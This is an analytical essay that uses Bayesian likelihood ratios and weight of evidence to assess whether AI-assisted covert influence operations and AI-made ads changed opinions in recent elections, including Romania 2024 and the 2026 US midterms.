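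Their finding lowers the estimate of added effect for single fakes, but it matters less for fakes made in bulk. A few hundred dollars is trivial for one video, but at $300 each, a thousand would cost $300,000. The collection is also limited to cases that journalists noticed, so it provides little evidence about private conversations or large numbers of invented commenters.

US intelligence agencies reviewed the same election in a classified report, which they completed in 2025 and had not released in a public version as of September 2026. According to Matishak (2026), in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found*, several people familiar with the report said the agencies had found no evidence that a foreign adversary successfully interfered. The agencies also concluded that Russia, China and Iran had all run influence campaigns. Russia's was the most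 significant and aimed to help Donald Trump, while China's targeted specific races.

The value of this finding depends on what "successfully" means.

| Possible meaning | What the agencies would need to know | Bearing on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody altered votes, voter records or counts | Whether anyone broke into election systems | None |
| No campaign reached many Americans | Audience figures from many platforms | Evidence against reach |
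| No campaign changed many opinions | Surveys with a comparison group | Evidence against effect |
| No campaign changed who won | How people would otherwise have voted | Evidence against a decisive effect only |

The first meaning seems the most likely. In their public report on the 2020 election, the agencies used "interference" for attacks on the technical side of voting and "influence" for the wider effort to affect how people vote. In their report on Russia's 2016 campaign, they said they had not assessed its impact on the outcome. Matishak also quotes Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, who referred specifically to election infrastructure and vote counting when describing the agencies' long-standing view.

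If the agencies used the word in this technical sense, the finding was equally likely whether or not foreign persuasion worked, so its likelihood ratio for an effect on opinion is 1. Earlier public reviews said that foreign governments had avoided hacking because they believed influence campaigns were more effective, but the governments may have been wrong.

### Romania's annulled election

The hardest case for sceptics is the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put below 10%, came first with 23%. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

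The forecasts missed by at least 13 points. If forecast errors followed a bell curve with a typical error of 3 points, a miss that large would happen about once in 100,000 elections. This mostly shows that the bell curve doesn't suit little-known candidates, whose support can grow quickly and whose voters pollsters may fail to reach. Even so, a sceptic can't call the result normal.

Intelligence documents that Romania's president declassified before the ruling contained evidence of coordinated promotion on TikTok. About 25,000 accounts had become very active in the two weeks before the vote. One user had paid $381,000 in a month to people who promoted Georgescu, although Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. Influencers had also been paid for videos that described an ideal president without naming anyone, while comments underneath named Georgescu. The Romanian investigative site Snoop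 later reported that the National Liberal Party, a rival, had paid for one of the influencer campaigns that ended up benefiting him.

There was much less evidence about AI. The court listed the non-transparent use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence" among its reasons, along with undeclared funding, but it did not explain what the AI had done. None of the main findings requires a language model, since people can run accounts in bulk, pay influencers and post the same comment many times without one. TikTok's recommendation system is also a form of AI, and it probably affected who saw the videos, but it selects videos rather than writing persuasive text.

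There are other explanations for the surge. Many Romanians were angry with the established parties, and the court had barred another far-right candidate, Diana Șoșoacă, a month before. When Romania repeated the election in May 2025, the authorities barred Georgescu from running and watched TikTok much more closely. George Simion, a nationalist who had supported Georgescu after the annulment, still won 41% in the first round before losing the run-off to Nicușor Dan. In November 2024 the two men together had won about 37%. Many voters therefore did want such a candidate, though the TikTok campaign may have affected which one they chose, and the annulment may have won Simion some votes.

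Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance to the claim that covert, paid promotion had a large effect on this election, and thinks the upset was five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The reader's estimate should then rise to 56%. For the claim that language models caused the upset, that ratio should be close to 1, because paid promotion could have produced the same result without them. A ratio of 1.1 would raise a 20% estimate only to about 22%.

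The annulment is not independent evidence of an effect, because the judges could decide that the campaign had broken the rules without estimating how many votes changed. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, warned courts against annulling elections on the basis of classified intelligence alone. It also noted how hard it is to prove that online campaigning affected a result.

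Fewer than 3,000 votes, about 0.03% of those cast, separated second place from third in the election, so a shift far too small for any poll to detect would have changed who reached the run-off.

Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025 involved clearer use of a language model and had a less surprising result. Drozdiak reports that Anthropic disabled accounts that had used Claude to create and distribute material for Russian state media, including fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu. Sandu's party kept its majority, with about half the vote. It might have done better without the fabrications, but any effect they had was too small to achieve what Russia presumably wanted.

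### The American midterms: advertising

The best figures on AI in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 concern open advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, identified 33 AI-made ads in its first count in May. Its *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), published on 15 October, reports 220 ads, with $137 million spent on them. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports a post-election total of $187 million.

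Part of this growth may come from a broader search. For its May release, *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, the Wesleyan Media Project followed news reports, looked for AI disclaimers and watched for deepfakes, which are videos that show people doing or saying things they never did. By September it was also looking for other AI visuals. News reports tend to feature provocative ads, so the count may miss duller ones. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that only 27% of the 220 ads disclosed their use of AI, and that only 30 states require some form of disclosure.

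The sum is large, but it is less than 3% of all political ad spending, which had passed $7 billion for the election cycle by 29 October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). Even if each dollar spent on AI-made ads had persuaded twice as many people as a dollar spent on ordinary ads, the benefit would have been the same as raising all ad spending by less than 3%. The effect could have been greater in races where the ads were concentrated. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that one online ad, in which an AI-generated James Talarico sings a parody of "My Favorite Things", drew millions of views.

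Republican advertisers were behind 81% of the 220 AI-made ads and Democrats behind 12%, and the Republican share had reached about 90% by Deck's final count. Researchers could use this imbalance to test whether the ads were unusually persuasive. If they were, Republicans should have done better relative to forecasts in the places where the ads ran most. But advertisers spend most in close races, so researchers would need to compare neighbouring areas with similar contests but different amounts of AI advertising.

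Republican campaigns also used AI in ways that ad counts leave out, which makes such a comparison harder to interpret. According to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), strategists had AI simulate voters' reactions to events such as the Iran war and scan social media for trends. One operative expected AI agents to phone voters and try to persuade them. Greenwood cites a survey in which 83% of political professionals used AI for work at least once a week, up from 59% a year earlier. If AI helped a campaign write a better script for human actors, the ad would count as ordinary, and any benefit from AI would be included in the comparison group's results.

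### The midterms: foreign operations and the early verdict

US officials expected foreign campaigns before the midterms. People familiar with the intelligence told Drozdiak that Russia had been the most aggressive and was trying to discredit lawmakers who supported Ukraine. China was targeting races that mattered to its relations with the United States, and Iran was trying to weaken faith in the electoral system. Officials worried that the three would use AI-planned campaigns like those seen elsewhere, but it was unclear whether they were already doing so against the midterms.

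Matishak reports that officials saw a wider range of actors than before, including the Lebanese militia Hezbollah and others with fewer resources, and attributed the change to the spread of AI tools. If they are right, any effect that some of these groups had would not have occurred without those tools. The officials did not say that any of the groups had persuaded anyone.

The public was also less likely to hear about such campaigns. In 2024 the intelligence agencies issued public statements about foreign threats, sometimes more than once a week. In September 2026 officials told Congress that they planned two more classified reports before the election and no further public warnings. The administration had also closed the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and the intelligence agencies' Foreign Malign Influence Center, which it accused of restricting free speech. Both changes lower the detection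 probability *d*, so government silence is weaker evidence that no campaigns are happening in 2026 than it was in 2024.

The first assessments were reassuring. NPR said in a post-election headline that AI-generated ads had not swayed voters, and CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) reached a similar conclusion on 12 November. Experts told CNA that the real harm may have been deeper divisions and weaker trust.

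It is early to judge covert activity nine days after an election. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* argues that the most important uses of AI in these midterms may not be known until 2027 or later. Its example is Trump's 2016 campaign, which publicly dismissed the use of data while relying on digital advertising and on voters' social media data from the firm Cambridge Analytica. That example shows only that the use of such methods can be discovered late, as the later revelations did not establish how many votes the methods had changed.

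Suppose early verdicts like these had an 85% chance of appearing if covert operations using language models were changing opinions on a large scale, and a 95% chance if they were not. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.9, which lowers a 20% estimate that they were changing opinions to 18%. The two chances are close because a shift of a point or two would have been too small to notice, and few people had yet looked for one.

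### The midterms: voters who asked a chatbot

Surveys give a better idea of how many voters a slanted or mistaken chatbot could have reached. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 American adults from 12 to 18 October. About half of American adults use chatbots, but only 8% said they were using them for information on the 2026 elections. Most of that 8% wanted to know about candidates or issues.

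Earlier surveys had suggested a larger number. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) found in May that 15% of registered voters planned to get political information from chatbots. Another survey, cited by Xinhua, found that one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot. These surveys covered voters rather than all adults and asked about plans. Dimock's point about turnout also applies, since people are poor at predicting their own behaviour and tend to report what they hope to do.

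On the other hand, the 8% leaves out people who see AI-written answers without asking a chatbot. In the survey that Xinhua cites, about two in five voters had received election details from an AI summary in a search engine. A chatbot's owner has much less room to persuade in a short summary than in a conversation, but a false sentence at the top of a search page could reach several times as many people.

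If only the 8% were exposed and they voted at the same rate as everyone else, one in eight of them would have had to switch to the same candidate to raise that candidate's vote share by 1 point. That is a very large effect for people who mostly wanted facts. If 40% of voters were exposed, one in forty of them switching would be enough.

Ordinary errors could also affect whether people vote. Bode and Groome describe an audit in which chatbot answers about when, where and how to vote were mostly 92% to 95% accurate, with lower accuracy in Spanish than in English or Chinese. If Spanish speakers got more wrong answers, fewer of them might vote.

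### Effects that vote counts miss

An operation that aims to weaken trust can succeed without changing any votes. Election officials regard public trust as their most valuable asset, according to Bode and Groome, and Iran's campaign targeted it. To measure a loss of trust, researchers could ask the same people before and after an election whether they trust the vote count, and record which false stories they saw. They would also have to separate the operation's effect from those of more prominent influences. In a national address in June 2026, for example, Trump said that American elections had been left vulnerable to being "rigged and stolen". News coverage of AI fakes may also lower trust. If so, wide coverage of a failed operation could do more damage than the operation itself.

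These surveys need to be large. If about half of people trust the count, a survey with two separate groups of 2,600, together roughly the size of Pew's sample, could reliably detect a difference of about 4 percentage points between people who saw a false story and people who did not. Detecting a 1-point difference would take about 39,000 people in each group. Interviewing the same people twice reduces the number needed, because each person's first answer serves as a comparison. This approach works best if researchers choose at random who sees a correction or a warning, since people who come across false stories on their own may already have trusted elections less.

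Harassment changes who takes part. Threats or fake sexual images may drive a candidate to withdraw or a journalist to stop reporting, and vote counts don't include candidates who never stood. The Chinese operators who recorded that dissidents had posted less were measuring this kind of success. Researchers could measure it too by comparing how often targets post, appear in public or seek re-election before and after an attack, and by following similar people who weren't attacked. Confidential interviews would help, because people who give up under pressure often don't say why in public.

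In local races, a small operation could change the result. If 5,000 people voted in a council election and the winner led by 40 votes, 21 people switching from the winner to the loser would reverse the result. An operator whose messages persuade one voter in a hundred would need to reach 2,100 of the winner's supporters. In a Senate race with 4 million voters and a lead of 40,000, the same operator would need to reach about 2 million. People would also be less likely to notice the local operation, because fewer reporters and researchers follow such races, and Dimock notes that some localities have no reliable polls.

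Turnout is easier to study than persuasion, because American states record who voted, though not for whom. Before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024, thousands of voters got a phone call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November. A researcher with the list of numbers called could match it to the voter records and compare turnout with that of similar people who got no call. If the caller had picked the numbers at random from a longer list, this comparison would be nearly as good as an experiment. Only the platform is likely to know which users saw the messages in a covert social media campaign, so a similar study would need the platform's cooperation.

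## Adding up weak evidence

Most pieces of evidence about AI persuasion are too weak to settle anything on their own. *Amplification to Synthesis* (2026), for example, compares online influence activity in 2016 and 2024. The later posts had more varied wording and more targeted stories, as one would expect if language models wrote them. But the people running influence campaigns had eight years to learn that platforms look for repeated text, and the study does not confirm that AI caused the change. If such a change was 65% likely with models in wide use and 50% likely without them, its likelihood ratio is 1.3.

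A likelihood ratio of 1.3 would raise an estimate of 20% to about 25%. Ten independent pieces of evidence with that ratio would have a combined ratio of 1.3^10, or about 13.8, and would raise the 20% estimate to about 78%. If all ten were reports of a single finding, their combined ratio would still be 1.3.

### Weight of evidence

Long multiplications are easier as sums. The weight of a piece of evidence is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, and I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, states the rule for using it: the logarithm of the starting odds plus the weight of the evidence gives the logarithm of the new odds. Good learned the method from Alan Turing while they were breaking German ciphers during the Second World War. They measured weight in *decibans*:

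weight in decibans = 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio)

A ratio of 2 is about 3 decibans, a ratio of 10 is 10, and a ratio of 1 is 0. Evidence against a claim has a negative weight. Starting odds of 1 to 4 are −6 decibans. Ten independent items, each with a ratio of 1.3, add 1.14 decibans each, or 11.4 in total. This brings the total to 5.4 decibans, or odds of about 3.4 to 1.

Good considered one deciban, a ratio of about 5 to 4, roughly the smallest weight of evidence that people can perceive. Weights of that size still add up. One of Good's examples compares a fair die with a loaded one that shows a six a third of the time. Each six multiplies the odds that the die is loaded by 2, and any other number multiplies them by 0.8, which is about −1 deciban. If the die is fair, a hundred throws will add up to about −31 decibans on average. That is a ratio of more than 1,000 to 1 in favour of the fair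 die, although no single throw changes the odds by more than a factor of 2.

The same example illustrates a theorem of Turing's that can be used to check likelihood ratios. If a hypothesis is false, the average likelihood ratio in its favour is exactly 1. For a fair die, the average ratio for "loaded" is 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 0.8 = 1. So it is a mistake to give both the exposure of an operation and the lack of any exposure a ratio above 1 for the same hypothesis.

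### Ten reports from one source

Pieces of evidence can simply be added up only if they are independent. In August 2026 Quiroz-Gutierrez reported on the International Burke Institute, the supposed expert community promoted from Russia. Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, and Tom's Hardware, in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank*, also reported on it. All three relied on the same OpenAI report.

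We can test whether one piece of evidence depends on another by supposing that the second is false and asking whether the first would still count. If OpenAI had misread its logs, all three accounts of what it found there would be worthless. The denials from researchers whom the institute had listed would still count, because those researchers knew whether they had joined it. The leftover model text that Icard and colleagues found on CopyCop's websites would still count too, because finding it didn't require a company's logs.

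The same test works for research. Bailey and Torres report a 3.9-point shift among likely Trump voters. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that opposition voters moved 10 points or more in many cases, and Olejnik warns of influence at scale. All three draw on the same papers in *Nature* and *Science* from December 2025, so they are not three separate findings.

Many items are only partly dependent. Good's more general approach is to judge each new item as if one already knew the earlier ones. Suppose the first of ten items has a ratio of 1.3 and each later one adds half as much weight because it partly repeats the earlier ones. Each later ratio is then about 1.14, and the ten ratios multiply to 4.2.

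The test can miss a flaw that several studies share. Most of the big persuasion experiments paid people to talk to a chatbot. Each result would still hold if another were false, but if paid participants are unusually easy to persuade, all the results are too high. Counting such a group of studies once, with a wide range, is safer than multiplying them as if they were independent.

### Where the starting odds come from

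Good describes a similar difficulty in court. The starting probability that a defendant is guilty is tiny if we treat the defendant as a random person in the world, but much larger if we know they live in the town where the crime took place. The starting odds for AI persuasion also depend on which past cases we compare it with.

Earlier covert campaigns are the closest match because they had the same aims and often the same sponsors. The Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation on Twitter had no detectable effect on attitudes or voting. But people had to write every post in those campaigns, and researchers can study only the ones that were exposed.

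Earlier media technologies provide many more cases. *Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) places the alarm about AI and elections in a recurring cycle of panics over new technology. When radio spread, people feared mass manipulation, and when Photoshop appeared, they feared that nobody would trust a photograph again. The paper also cites evidence that political advertising has modest effects. In one experiment, a campaign showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. Removing political ads from Facebook and Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 US election had no detectable effect on turnout or on people's views of the candidates.

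But a list of panics leaves out the technologies that did change politics. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in January 2026, argues that the printing press helped people challenge state authority and that broadcasting gave governments and parties a tool for mass persuasion.

In a third group of cases, a fall in cost changed what people did. One example is the jump in American spending on AI-made political ads between 2024 and 2026. Campaigners also adapted to chatbots. Xinhua reports that Run for Something, a left-wing group, launched a platform that tracks language models' answers about candidates and recommends ways to change them.

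These cases show that practice can change quickly after a slow start. Simon and Altay cite a review of the 2024 campaign in which most Democratic campaign teams used AI for small jobs such as drafting emails. A forecast for 2026 based on that review would have badly underestimated the use of AI in advertising. But the growth in spending is evidence only of use and scale.

A reader who relies on earlier covert campaigns and advertising will start with low odds on reach and added effect, and one who relies on falling costs will start with higher odds. Neither should count the same evidence again in the later calculation. For example, someone who starts low because advertising has small effects can't add the advertising experiments as new evidence.

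### One caught operation

Anthropic caught a Kenyan operator who had no real audience, as far as the company could find. A match between the company's logs and posts on the web would be extremely unlikely if operators never used language models, so the likelihood ratio for use is at least 100. A reader who started at even odds would move to 99%.

The case is slight evidence against wide reach, because a caught operation would be a little more likely to have an audience if some covert operation were reaching millions. Suppose the chance that a caught operation has no audience is 90% if such reach exists somewhere and 95% if it does not. The ratio of these is about 0.95, which lowers an estimate of 20% to 19%. For the claim of added effect, a ratio of 0.99 would lower an estimate of 10% to 9.9%.

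Multiplying the ratios for thirty such cases as if they were independent would give a ratio of 0.21 for reach. That is far too strong, because the same few companies found most of the cases, and careless operators are the easiest to find. The whole record should therefore count as one entry.

A larger case is Dark Clark, the Russian operation in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny, it was the first Category 5 operation that OpenAI had disrupted. The case raises the estimate of how many people covert operations reach, but it is little evidence of how much language models add to their effect, because the operators used ChatGPT mainly for reports to a superior.

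### A ledger for three claims

In this ledger, *use* means that covert operators regularly work with language models. *Reach* means that at least one covert operation in the past two years showed text from a language model to ten million people. *Added effect* means that, over the same period, covert operations changed the minds of at least one in a hundred adults in some country, and those people would not have changed their minds if the operations had not used language models.

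The likelihood ratios below are illustrative judgments. For use, every entry except the caught operations has a ratio of about 1.

| Evidence | Reach | Added effect | Reason for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught operations | 0.8 to 1.3 | 0.9 to 1.1 | Most had small audiences, but a few got into news media |
| Silence about larger ones | 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.9 | An operation with wide reach has perhaps a 30% to 80% chance of exposure; an effect could also come from many smaller operations together |
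| Chatbot audits | 1.0 to 1.3 | 1.0 to 1.2 | Chatbots sometimes repeat planted claims, but nobody knows how many users see them |
| Experiments | 1 | 0.8 to 1.8 | Chatbots out-persuaded people in arranged conversations, but eight weeks with a slanted assistant had little effect |
| Elections | 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.0 | Nobody has traced a result to covert AI persuasion, but a shift of a point would not be noticeable |
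| All five multiplied | 0.14 to 1.18 | 0.23 to 2.14 | |

The first two rows could easily count the same evidence twice, since "only small operations have come to light" and "no large ones have come to light" are nearly the same observation. To avoid this, the silence row covers the lack of a known large case, and the row for caught operations covers only what the known cases suggest about operations in general, so its value stays close to 1.

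The next table applies these ratios to a sceptical starting point and an alarmed one. Each middle value is the geometric mean of the two ends of its range.

| Claim and reader | Start | All ratios low | All ratios at their middle | All ratios high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, sceptical | 10% | 1.6% | 4% | 12% |
| Reach, alarmed | 50% | 13% | 29% | 54% |
| Added effect, sceptical | 5% | 1.2% | 4% | 10% |
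| Added effect, alarmed | 30% | 9% | 23% | 48% |

On the question of use, the reader who starts at 50% and the reader who starts at 90% both end at 99% or above, because the evidence is strong enough that their starting odds hardly matter.

On the other two claims, the middle ratios lower everyone's estimate but leave the readers far apart. The alarmed reader's odds of wide reach are still nine times the sceptic's, because both readers multiplied their odds by the same number. Weak evidence can't bring their probabilities close together, but a combined ratio of 0.01 would lower them to about 1% and 0.1%, which is close enough for most purposes.

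The outer columns exaggerate the uncertainty if the errors in different rows are independent, because every judgment is then unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. But a reader with a general tendency towards alarm or doubt could misjudge every row in the same direction.

### The sceptical reading

Simon and Altay think the effect of AI-made misinformation is limited mainly by attention, because people have to see it and it competes with everything else on their screens. They also argue that demand limits misinformation more than supply does. People who want false stories that suit their views can already find plenty, and an old photograph with a false caption is usually good enough for them, so better fakes would not necessarily convince more people.

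Their review of the 2024 elections supports this. Of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in an Indian study, fewer than two dozen contained AI-generated content. Meta reported that less than 1% of the misinformation fact-checkers identified on its platforms during that year's elections was made with AI. Simon and Altay conclude that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, it "would have left clearer traces", for example in gaps between polls and results. They rule out strong effects, but not subtle ones.

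This argument depends on a high detection probability *d*. Simon and Altay write that large influence operations are "frequently detected and publicized", which is true but doesn't show that *d* is high. If investigators expose 40 operations a year, *d* would be 80% if there were 50 in total, but only 10% if there were 400. The counts from India and Meta also include only the AI content that somebody recognised. Simon and Altay's evidence about demand is more robust, because it applies even to operations nobody has found.

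The large persuasion experiments changed part of this position. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon accepts that chatbots can change people's opinions but still expects little effect on elections, because researchers paid the participants, while persuasive messages outside a study have to find an audience. Simon worries more that careless use of AI by governments, parties and news media will reduce public trust in them.

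### The alarmed reading

Schroeder and colleagues are concerned with *swarms*, groups of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities, coordinate, and adapt to people's replies with little human supervision. One operator could run thousands of them. A swarm could test many versions of a message, spread the one that worked best, and stay in a community for years.

The main harm Schroeder and colleagues describe is that a swarm could make a fringe opinion look popular. This could sway people without a persuasive argument, because they judge what is normal or reasonable partly by what others seem to think. UBC Science's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026) calls this false popularity "synthetic consensus". Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to harass critics until they withdraw from public life, fill the web with false text that later models learn from, and make people distrust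 everyone they meet online.

They have reasons to set *d* low. Existing methods flag accounts that behave suspiciously alike, but a swarm could vary its language and posting times. Olejnik adds that an operator could run a persuasion system on a single laptop without leaving a clear trail.

None of this is evidence that swarms exist. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues wrote in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026) that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect people and models to work together first, with people supplying local knowledge and trusted accounts. They also distinguish swarms from operations that only use AI to produce content. Most of the cases that companies have caught are of the second kind, so their small audiences are weak evidence about what a swarm could achieve.

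### What divides them

Decibans make it easy to see how much each input adds to the gap between a sceptic who uses the low end of every range in the ledger and an alarmed reader who uses the high end.

| Input | Gap on reach, in decibans | Gap on added effect, in decibans |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Silence | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Experiments | 0 | 3.5 |
| Caught operations | 2.1 | 0.9 |
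| Chatbot audits | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Elections | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Starting odds account for about half of each gap between the two readers. On reach, *d* accounts for most of the rest, because it determines how much silence counts as evidence. Arguing about elections would hardly bring the readers closer together.

The starting odds differ partly because the two sides explain past failures differently. Schroeder and colleagues also cite the Internet Research Agency's lack of effect in 2016, but they attribute it to the limits of human staff, who are expensive and slow to adjust their messages, and they expect AI to remove those limits. A sceptic could instead attribute it to voters being hard to persuade. If the sceptic is right, cheaper labour will not help much, but if the campaign failed because too few people wrote too few messages, its failure is weak evidence about what an operation with AI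 could do.

Some of the disagreement arises because the two sides mean different harms. Simon and Altay mainly assess effects on national elections in democracies. A swarm that drove ten journalists out of public life would do serious harm without changing an election or needing to reach ten million people. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues give another example from Africa, where only 36% of people used the internet in 2025. That limits a swarm's direct reach, but the people online include many journalists, officials and religious leaders, who may pass on what they see to people offline.

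The period matters just as much. Simon and Altay look back mainly at 2023 and 2024, although they also doubt that AI will have outsized effects in future. Schroeder and colleagues describe harms that may develop over the next few years. If both sides gave successful covert mass persuasion a 5% chance of happening in any one year, they would give it a 23% chance of happening at least once in five years. If the yearly chance doubled from 5% in the first year to 40% in the fourth, the chance of it happening at least once in those four years would be 59%. A person can therefore believe that very little has happened so far and still think the danger is serious.

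### How the same evidence can push two people apart

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) show in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that when two people read the same report and each becomes more convinced of their own view, both may be reasoning correctly.

They imagine two spectators, Alice and Bob, who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she becomes more confident that Smith is the better player. Bob thinks Smith is playing black, so he becomes more confident in Jones. Alice and Bob draw opposite conclusions from the same position because they disagree about a third fact, which is who is playing white.

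Jern and colleagues suggest that something similar may explain an earlier experiment on nuclear power. Supporters and opponents read the same description of a breakdown that engineers had safely contained, and each side became more certain of its view. Supporters may have expected breakdowns and seen the containment as proof that the safety systems work, while opponents may have considered any breakdown a sign of danger.

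Exposed influence operations can also be read both ways. Here the third fact is how much investigators can see. The table gives made-up probabilities of a long run of exposed operations with small audiences.

| How well investigators see | If mass persuasion is happening | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| They catch most large operations | 20% | 80% |
| They catch only careless operators | 60% | 30% |

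A record of failures counts against mass persuasion in the top row, because investigators would probably have caught the successes, but counts in favour of it in the bottom row, because successful methods attract more operators, including careless ones.

Suppose two readers accept all four numbers. The sceptic starts with a 20% estimate that mass persuasion is happening and is 90% sure that investigators have good visibility. On the sceptic's view, the record had a 24% chance of appearing if mass persuasion is happening (0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 60%) and a 75% chance if it is not. The ratio of these chances is 0.32, which lowers the sceptic's estimate from 20% to 7%. The alarmed reader starts at 50% and gives good visibility only a 10% chance. For this reader, the same two chances are 56% and 35%, so the ratio is 1.6 and the estimate rises to 62%.

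The two readers would do better to find out how often investigators miss an operation than to collect more reports of the same kind, which will not settle their disagreement. They could estimate this, for example, from tests in which researchers run an operation and reveal it later.

If the third fact affects the evidence only by making the claim more or less likely, people who agree on how the evidence arises must move in the same direction. When Jern and colleagues chose probabilities at random for three structures that allow beliefs to move apart, the beliefs did so in about 5% to 12% of trials. They claim only that the earlier experiments can't rule out this kind of reasoning, not that the people in them actually reasoned this way.

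This explanation can only excuse so much, because conservation of expected evidence still applies. As Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization*, this means that nobody who follows the standard rules can predict which way their own opinion will move. The alarmed reader above follows this rule only if they would have dropped from 50% to 40% had the run of small failures not appeared. Dorst argues that predictable polarization can be rational, but has to reject some of the standard assumptions to do so.

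### Errors in adding up

People often treat weak evidence as no evidence. A sceptic might dismiss *Amplification to Synthesis* because it doesn't prove that AI caused the change, then dismiss the next nine studies for similar reasons. If the ten studies were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.2, the sceptic would have ignored evidence with a combined ratio of 6.2. It is just as easy to overstate weak evidence. A headline writer who changes "consistent with AI" to "AI did it" treats a ratio of 1.3 as if it were 100.

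Counting one story twice is hard to avoid when papers cite the same research. Both swarm papers, for example, cite the study of DCWeekly, the Russian propaganda site. A reader who has already counted that study can still use the swarm papers' arguments, but the papers add no new evidence about DCWeekly.

Searching for evidence on only one side can produce almost any answer. Suppose there are ten independent findings that each have a ratio of 1.3 in favour of mass persuasion, and ten equally strong ones against it. All twenty multiply to 1, so they cancel out. Someone who searches only for exposed AI propaganda will find the first ten and calculate a ratio of 13.8. Someone who searches only for overblown fears will find the other ten and calculate 0.07. A fairer search would spend as long on the opposite view and include studies that found no effect.

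Another error is to switch between the five claims when one of them is challenged. An alarmed commentator who is asked for evidence that an operation changed opinions may cite the number of accounts that OpenAI banned, which is evidence of use. A sceptic who is shown that a false story reached a large audience may answer that it didn't change the election result, which is a claim about effect. People can reasonably change their minds about which claim matters most, as Simon did in moving from election results to trust in institutions. But the new claim needs its own starting odds and likelihood ratios, and switching to it shouldn't change the estimate for the old one.

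## Deciding in advance what would change the assessment

Readers who decide what the news means only after seeing it can treat any year as confirming their view, whether it brings many reports of persuasion campaigns or few. Suppose an alarmed reader and a sceptic both start with a 20% chance that covert mass persuasion is happening. Each year, whatever happens, the alarmed reader finds a reason to multiply the odds by 1.3 and the sceptic finds a reason to divide them by 1.3. After five years they are at 48% and 6%, although neither has learned anything.

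They could have avoided this by writing down, before the first year began, which events would raise or lower their estimates and by how much.

### What a test needs

A usable test includes the claim, the observation that would count, the period, the source that will settle it, and a likelihood ratio for each outcome. For example, the claim might be that at least one covert operation will show text from a language model to ten million people in 2027 or 2028. The observation would be a public report of such an operation by the end of 2028. The audience figures would have to come from the platform or from two research groups working separately.

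Suppose a reader gives such a report a 50% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 2% chance if it is false. A report would have a likelihood ratio of 25 and raise an estimate from 10% to 74%. The absence of a report would have a ratio of 0.51 and lower the estimate from 10% to 5%. People often leave out the second ratio, so they don't lower their estimate when a year passes without a report.

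Words such as "major" or "sophisticated" need a number, or the reader can redefine them later. The test should also say whether a report from 2029 about an operation in 2028 counts, since it can take years to expose an operation. Posting the test publicly with a date stops anyone from editing it afterwards.

The table gives four tests, with illustrative chances. The last two assume that somebody carries out the trial or the audit.

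| Result by the end of 2028 | Claim | Chance if true | Chance if false | Ratio if it happens | Ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Category 5 or 6 operation whose success depended on a model | Added effect | 15% | 3% | 5 | 0.88 |
| Leaked operator records that match independent data on a very large audience | Reach | 10% | 0.5% | 20 | 0.90 |
| A large field trial with a lasting effect | Added effect | 30% | 10% | 3 | 0.78 |
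| An audit with known detection power that finds a very large operation | Reach | 70% | 2% | 35 | 0.31 |

The first test requires evidence that a model did something an operation's staff could not have done. For instance, an AI company might find in its logs that the operators held months of live conversations in a language none of them spoke, and that a politician repeated a story from those conversations. A rating in the top two categories of the Breakout Scale is not enough. Dark Clark reached Category 5, but its operators used ChatGPT mainly for reports to a superior.

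Leaks so far have given only the operators' side, with no platform records to check it against. The GoLaxy papers describe plans, and the figures on China's "cyber special operations" came from the operators. A leaked list of accounts and posts would be much stronger evidence if the platform then published its own view counts for those posts, excluding views from the listed accounts. Someone who forged the list could not easily change the platform's records.

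For a field trial, fixing three outcomes in advance is better than fixing two. Suppose a trial splits 10,000 participants evenly between two groups and measures their opinions three months after the last message. The margin of error would be about 0.04 standard deviations.

| Effect after three months, in standard deviations | Chance if added effect is real | Chance if it isn't | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
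| 0.1 or more | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| Between 0.03 and 0.1 | 40% | 35% | 1.1 |
| Below 0.03 | 30% | 55% | 0.55 |

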